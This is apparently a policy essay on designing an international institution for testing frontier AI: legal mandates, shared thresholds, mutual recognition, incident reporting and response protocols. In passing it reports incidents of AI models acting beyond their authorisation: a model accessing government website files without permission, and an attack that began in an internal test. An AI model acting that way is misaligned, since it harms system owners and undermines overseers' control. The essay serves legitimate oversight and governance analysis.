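This is a good answer for the training of the largest models, which needs big and visible data centres, but it is weaker as a measure of danger. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Unlike a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium, a computing threshold can become outdated as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the same year that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with a sixty-fourth of the computing, far below the European Union's threshold.

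Defenders of the comparison can also point to how the IAEA grew. In 1959 it had one reactor to inspect, and some of its members doubted that inspection was feasible. It gained wider powers after it had carried out limited inspections successfully and a scandal had shown that they were not enough. AI evaluators could expand their role in the same way, without a treaty or a material like plutonium to monitor. They would still need something to offer the countries they inspect, as the IAEA did with nuclear technology. They would also need more time than Iraq's neighbours would have had if the Gulf War had not exposed Iraq's nuclear programme.

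## What a lasting institution for AI testing would need

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York, some of them raised the idea of an international institution to oversee frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had reached 21, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories made three requests:

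- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

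The word "mandatory" is weaker here than it looks, because the leaders addressed that request to companies and no leader promised to pass a law. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement does not set up an agency or define the thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Half of the Network's ten members did (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore). But none of the twelve leading developers counted earlier has its headquarters in a country whose own leader signed. The European Commission is the only signatory with strong legal powers over any of these developers.

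An institution that did what the leaders asked would need at least seven things, and governments already have parts of some of them.

| Requirement | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate for evaluators | The European Commission's powers; nothing comparable in the United States or Britain |
| Common tests and thresholds | The Network's guidance on automated tests; no known shared thresholds |
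| Mutual recognition | None |
| Rules for sharing sensitive findings | A few agreements between pairs of governments, with unclear coverage of unreleased models |
| Incident reporting | Duties on companies in the EU and some American states; a US–China channel that may not work yet |
| Agreed response to a dangerous result | None known |
| Secretariat, budget and membership rules | A coordinating country for the Network; no known staff or budget of its own |

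### A legal mandate

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would give CAISI a basis in statute and others that would make AI testing or reporting compulsory.

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds | Introduced in February |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Through committee in June |
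| Great American AI Act | Establish CAISI in law, with $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | Draft that led to the narrower FRONTIER Act |
| American AI Security Act (House) | Require NSA review of powerful models before release | Introduced in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee since July |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more than the $20 million a year the bill would authorise, Roll Call reported. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has estimated that the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The $20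 million would be twice what Congress provided for 2026, but the bill would only authorise that spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

None of the bills to codify CAISI is known to require developers to hand over their models. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is to secure American leadership in AI, so the centre could have a firm legal basis without any duty to foreign governments.

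The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would go much further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA their models, with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review them, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, which is a sensible protection against delays caused by too few staff. But an intelligence agency would hold the results, and it would probably find it harder than a standards agency to share them with Kenya or the European Union.

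These bills lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, by 56 to 44 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but thought that divided government left their scope and timing uncertain.

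Britain hasn't legislated either. Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article in LabourList, complained that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year later, and proposed making AISI the regulator.

A narrow law would be enough for an international testing scheme. It could require developers of the most capable models to give the national evaluator a nearly finished version of each model, with a way to turn off the safeguards, two weeks before release. It could also let the evaluator share serious findings with named foreign counterparts. The evaluator wouldn't need the power to license or block models.

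Requiring tests by law might still make them worse. Companies now give AISI things that are hard to specify in a statute, such as early checkpoints and engineers who answer questions. A company forced to take part might send lawyers instead and hand over only the legal minimum. This is a good argument for keeping the voluntary agreements alongside the law, but not for relying on them alone. A legal minimum doesn't stop a company from offering more, and without one AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

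### Common tests and thresholds

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union promised to identify shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They also promised to develop compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. More than two years later, the Network has made some progress on testing methods, but the governments are not known to have agreed on any threshold.

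Governments could start with one threshold, in cybersecurity, where the public evidence is best. It might, for example, cover any model that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. Governments would keep this description fixed but let the Network replace the test for it every six months. If a model crossed the threshold, they would only have to tell one another and discuss it.

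Any such test needs a pass mark, and results near it will depend partly on luck. Suppose the rule is that a model crosses the threshold if it succeeds in at least 10 of 20 runs, and that a certain model really succeeds 40% of the time. It would still reach 10 successes in about 24% of evaluations. Two competent evaluators would therefore disagree about it

2 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 37%

of the time, without either making a mistake. Governments would need to agree beforehand what to do about a split result. The cautious choice is to meet if either evaluator reports a crossing, which is affordable because a meeting costs little.

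Many evaluators would object that any fixed threshold encourages companies to train for the test and keep their models just below the threshold. A company could also split a dangerous ability between two products. Evaluators can make training for the test harder by keeping some tasks secret and changing them often. They can do little about a company that deliberately stays just below the threshold, though its model would also be somewhat less dangerous than one above it.

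### Mutual recognition and the number of tests

Suppose that five developers each release four models a year, and that ten governments want to test every model.

5 × 4 = 20 models

20 × 10 = 200 evaluations

If one government instead leads on each model and a second confirms its main findings, they need only

20 × 2 = 40 evaluations.

That would save 160 of the 200 evaluations, or 80%, though governments are not running all 200 today because few of them get unreleased models. In practice, the other eight governments would gain findings they now lack, and developers would deal with two evaluators per model instead of ten.

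The evaluations could be longer, too. If the ten governments have 400 weeks of work by testing teams to spend, they can give each of 200 evaluations two weeks or each of 40 evaluations ten weeks. Whether this finds more dangers depends on how much the extra time helps. Suppose a two-week evaluation has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten independent evaluations would find it with probability

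1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

Two longer evaluations would do as well only if each had about a 67% chance of finding it. Ten weeks of work might achieve that. But if both teams use the same software and tasks, they may miss the same things, and the second test would add little. The confirming government should therefore use different tasks, as the British and American institutes did with o1 in 2024.

Fewer tests would also mean fewer chances for secrets to leak. If each evaluation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 18% with 200 evaluations and 4% with 40.

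In return, each government would have to trust tests that it didn't run. It would have to believe that:

- the lead evaluator is competent and will report bad news about its own country's companies;
- the confirming evaluator gets the same version of the model, with the same access;
- both can keep the model and the findings safe;
- the developer's own government will let a foreign evaluator in.

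If all five developers were American, the White House's reported request in September would have removed the last of these conditions. A useful rule would require at least one of the two evaluators to come from outside the developer's home country, since otherwise nobody independent checks the result.

This kind of trust can take decades to develop. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. But American officials wanted to assess the European inspectors first, and they did not finish recognising every member state's authorities until 2019. Trust can also disappear within days. Foreign aviation authorities had long relied on American certification of Boeing's aircraft. After the second of two 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. European regulators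 then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again.

Governments could begin by accepting each other's data without accepting each other's conclusions, as they do for chemicals. For example, Canada might accept a British count of how many attacks a model completed but decide for itself whether Canadian banks could use the model. Britain and Germany might be good candidates for a trial, because the AI Security Institute's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* commits them to working together on AI risks.

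Any agreement should let a government repeat another country's test when it has a specific doubt, because no government should leave the final decision about its national security to another country's test. If governments repeated the tests for every model, though, they would be back to 200 evaluations.

### Sharing sensitive findings

A government that relies on a foreign test needs more than a verdict, but it doesn't always need to know how to reproduce the attack. Evaluators could split each serious finding into two parts. All members would receive the name and version of the model, the type of danger, its severity and how sure the evaluators are. Only governments that had to repeat the test or fix the problem would receive the working jailbreak or the record of the attack. Cybersecurity teams already share information in a similar way under the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colour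 labels to show how widely recipients may share it.

Developers are the biggest obstacle, because they supply models in confidence. The Senate bill offers them some reassurance, since it would exempt confidential material given to the centre from public records requests, according to PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). This would keep the material from journalists and rivals, but a company may also worry about officials in allied countries that have competing developers. Access agreements could specify in advance which foreign evaluators may receive findings, and what kinds. The company could see each notice and correct errors before it went out, but shouldn't be able to block it.

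### Reporting incidents

Some incidents are already international. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation, Business Standard reported.

The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks are a good model for reporting these cases. A country must notify the organisation within 24 hours after finding that an event meets at least two of four criteria, such as being unexpected or being likely to spread abroad. The Network's members could agree to notify a named contact in every other member within 72 hours after learning that an AI agent has broken into a real system, if the system is abroad or the agent may still be active. They could send the first notice before they know the cause.

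Governments can only pass on what companies tell them. The AI Kill Switch Act would make American companies report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore have missed the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. In response to that attack, Suhas Subramanyam, another member of Congress, tried to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations on reporting, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which would make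 them due by about the beginning of February 2027.

A country that reports honestly may suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government might keep quiet about an AI incident if it expected others to ban its companies' models. The members could promise not to restrict trade based on a first notice alone. That promise wouldn't hold in an emergency, but most incidents are not emergencies, and victims often make them public anyway.

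### Responding to a dangerous result

Governments are unlikely to promise that they will block a model, but they might agree on steps to take before its release:

1. The evaluator tells the developer and the confirming evaluator within a day.
2. It gives the other members a short warning within three days.
3. The confirming evaluator repeats the test, and the developer's home government asks the company to wait up to two weeks for the result.
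4. If the second test agrees, the members meet, and each decides what to do.

Warnings should follow one positive result and delays should depend on two, because repeating a test reduces false alarms but also misses more real dangers. Suppose that one of the 20 models is dangerous, that an evaluation detects danger 80% of the time, and that it wrongly flags 10% of safe models. One evaluation per model would produce 1.9 false alarms a year. If both evaluators had to agree, there would be 0.19, but they would catch the dangerous model only 64% of the time. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the two evaluators' mistakes are independent.)

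The hardest problem is that a government may prefer to use a dangerous ability rather than disclose it. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret so that it could exploit it. The NSA's tool leaked, and in 2017 attackers used it to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted much of Britain's health service. Officials who learn that a model can break into hardened networks will face the same temptation. An agreement limited to models that companies are about to release has a better chance of working, because a government could not keep the abilities of those models to itself for long. Such an agreement would do little about models that a government keeps for its own use.

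### Staff, money and members

The institution wouldn't need to test anything itself at first. About 15 people could keep the list of contacts, assign lead and confirming evaluators, store results and write an annual report on which members kept their promises. At €200,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost €3 million in total, or €300,000 for each of ten members. An existing organisation such as the OECD could house them, as it does the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force.

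Britain could easily pay for the office alone. Its latest budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes frontier AI testing and cyber defence, according to 10 Downing Street. But an office that depends on one government for money may come to serve that government, and fixed contributions from several governments over several years would protect it better.

Membership rules are harder to settle than the budget. If members decide by consensus, the United States can veto any decision, but if they decide by majority, it may leave and withdraw its models from testing. The members could require consensus for new duties and a two-thirds vote for technical matters such as updating a test. A government should qualify for membership by showing that it can protect secrets and by letting a foreign evaluator test its companies' models. These conditions would be the same for every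 government, so in principle China could meet them and the United States could fail to.

A body this small could easily become one of the zombie organisations that Julia Gray described. Its founders could reduce the risk by requiring it to close after a set period, say five years, unless the members voted to renew it.

### Competing designs

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed certifying governments instead of companies. An international organisation would check whether each country's rules for civilian AI met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods that use AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. The idea draws on civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines from adding flights to the US if that country's safety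 oversight falls short.

Under this design, each government regulates its own developers, so the international body never has to see a secret model. But the United States would probably fail certification today, since it has no federal requirement to test frontier models. Other countries would then have to block products that contain American AI, and few would be willing to. Certification could work well for latecomers once the largest AI powers had accepted it.

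Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert agreement about opportunities and risks;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, to set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to widen access to the technology;
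- an AI Safety Project, to bring leading researchers together with large amounts of computing power.

The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report already do some of the commission's work. The Network writes guidance, which is a small part of the governance organisation's work, but it monitors nobody. The last two bodies have their own difficulties, because wider access can spread dangerous abilities and a joint safety project might draw researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models.

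More recent proposals mostly involve stronger commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty that would apply above a threshold of computing power. A network of national institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a new treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Fortune (2026) reported a more modest request from some AI company employees, who in July asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

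| Design | Who answers to it | Main source of pressure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | Governments | Loss of trade | Excluding the United States or China would cost the others too much |
| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Governments that adopt its standards | Monitoring and reputation | Keeping standards current |
| Strengthened Network | National evaluators | Loss of shared results | No power over developers |
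| New treaty body | Governments, and developers through national law | Legal duty | Slow to negotiate; the leading states may stay out |

A strengthened Network could do the most in the next two years because it already has members and some shared methods, and countries wouldn't have to ratify anything. It could run a trial of mutual recognition and set up an incident list, and most countries wouldn't need new laws for either. It couldn't make a developer delay a release, so supporters of a treaty are right that it would be inadequate if testing found a serious danger.

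### Britain's G20 plan and the dispute over order

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced at the UN on 22 September that AI would be at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He has since named the result he wants the Manchester Compact, and leaders would agree to it at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The date comes from International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, which also lists his four principles:

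- People keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public.

The checks by independent experts come closest to an obligation to allow testing, but as worded they would let a company choose its own experts.

ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reported that Burnham compared his method with the small working groups that the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Those groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. The comparison supports building on the Network, because in 2009 the G20 enlarged an existing forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board. But the G20 was responding to a crisis that had hit every member's economy at once. AI has caused nothing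 comparable, although Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November.

Unlike the Network, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to global rules could block an agreement. Only five of the G20's 19 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) signed the September statement when it came out, along with the European Commission for the EU.

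Britain plans to seek agreement on technical standards first, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report of early December. AISI was due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. The report also described a tight timetable and disagreements inside the British government.

Others want political agreement first. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of AI companies, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). In early December 2026, no such agreement was close.

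The case for starting with technical work is that leaders can't sensibly promise to act on a threshold that nobody can measure. Evaluators can also keep working while their governments quarrel, and have a draft ready when an accident makes leaders want one. The case against is that technical work can replace decisions, since the Network's members can keep improving their guidance for years without anyone promising to follow it. Good relations between the British and American evaluators also didn't prevent the White House's request in September.

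Whether technical work or political agreement should come first depends on the task. Officials can agree on report formats, contact lists and trials of confirmatory tests without their leaders. But they can't secure access to another country's unreleased models or promise a joint response, and more years of technical work won't change that. So if the Manchester Compact contains only one specific duty, governments should promise not to stop a developer from giving its model to an agreed foreign evaluator. Trump would probably resist this, but he would have to concede much less than he would under common regulation.

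### The case against an institution

**Leading companies could capture it.** They employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and evaluators depend on them for access, so they could shape the tests to suit themselves. Aviation is again a warning, because the American regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The cost of compliance also favours big companies. If testing cost a developer $5 million per model, four releases a year would cost $20 million. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion, and 20% for one that earned $100 million.

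To limit regulatory capture, governments could pay for the tests, publish evaluators' financial interests and exempt developers far from the frontier. They would still depend on the companies' expertise. But companies already choose their own thresholds and many of their own evaluators, so only a badly designed institution would give them more influence than they have now.

**The institution could entrench today's leaders.** A few countries with capable evaluators would decide which models count as dangerous, and they might judge their rivals' models the most dangerous. Countries that joined later would inherit rules they hadn't written. States without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its supporters have never fully answered it. Applying the same entry conditions to everyone and rotating the job of confirming evaluator would help. India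 or Brazil might reasonably want something more concrete, such as training for its evaluators and an equal vote on the tests.

**It could slow useful work.** If AI cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, a developer that waits an extra month for testing falls behind a rival that doesn't wait by a factor of

2^(1/4.7) = 1.16,

or about 16%. Defenders of networks would also wait longer for tools that find flaws. The delay would hurt most if some developers stayed outside the scheme, since they would gain customers by skipping the tests.

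Evaluators can avoid part of this delay by testing an early checkpoint while the developer finishes training, then spending a few days on the final version. A fixed deadline, after which the company may release the model even if the evaluators haven't finished, would protect the company from slow officials. It would also give the company an incentive to stall until time ran out, so the countdown should start only when the evaluators have a working model.
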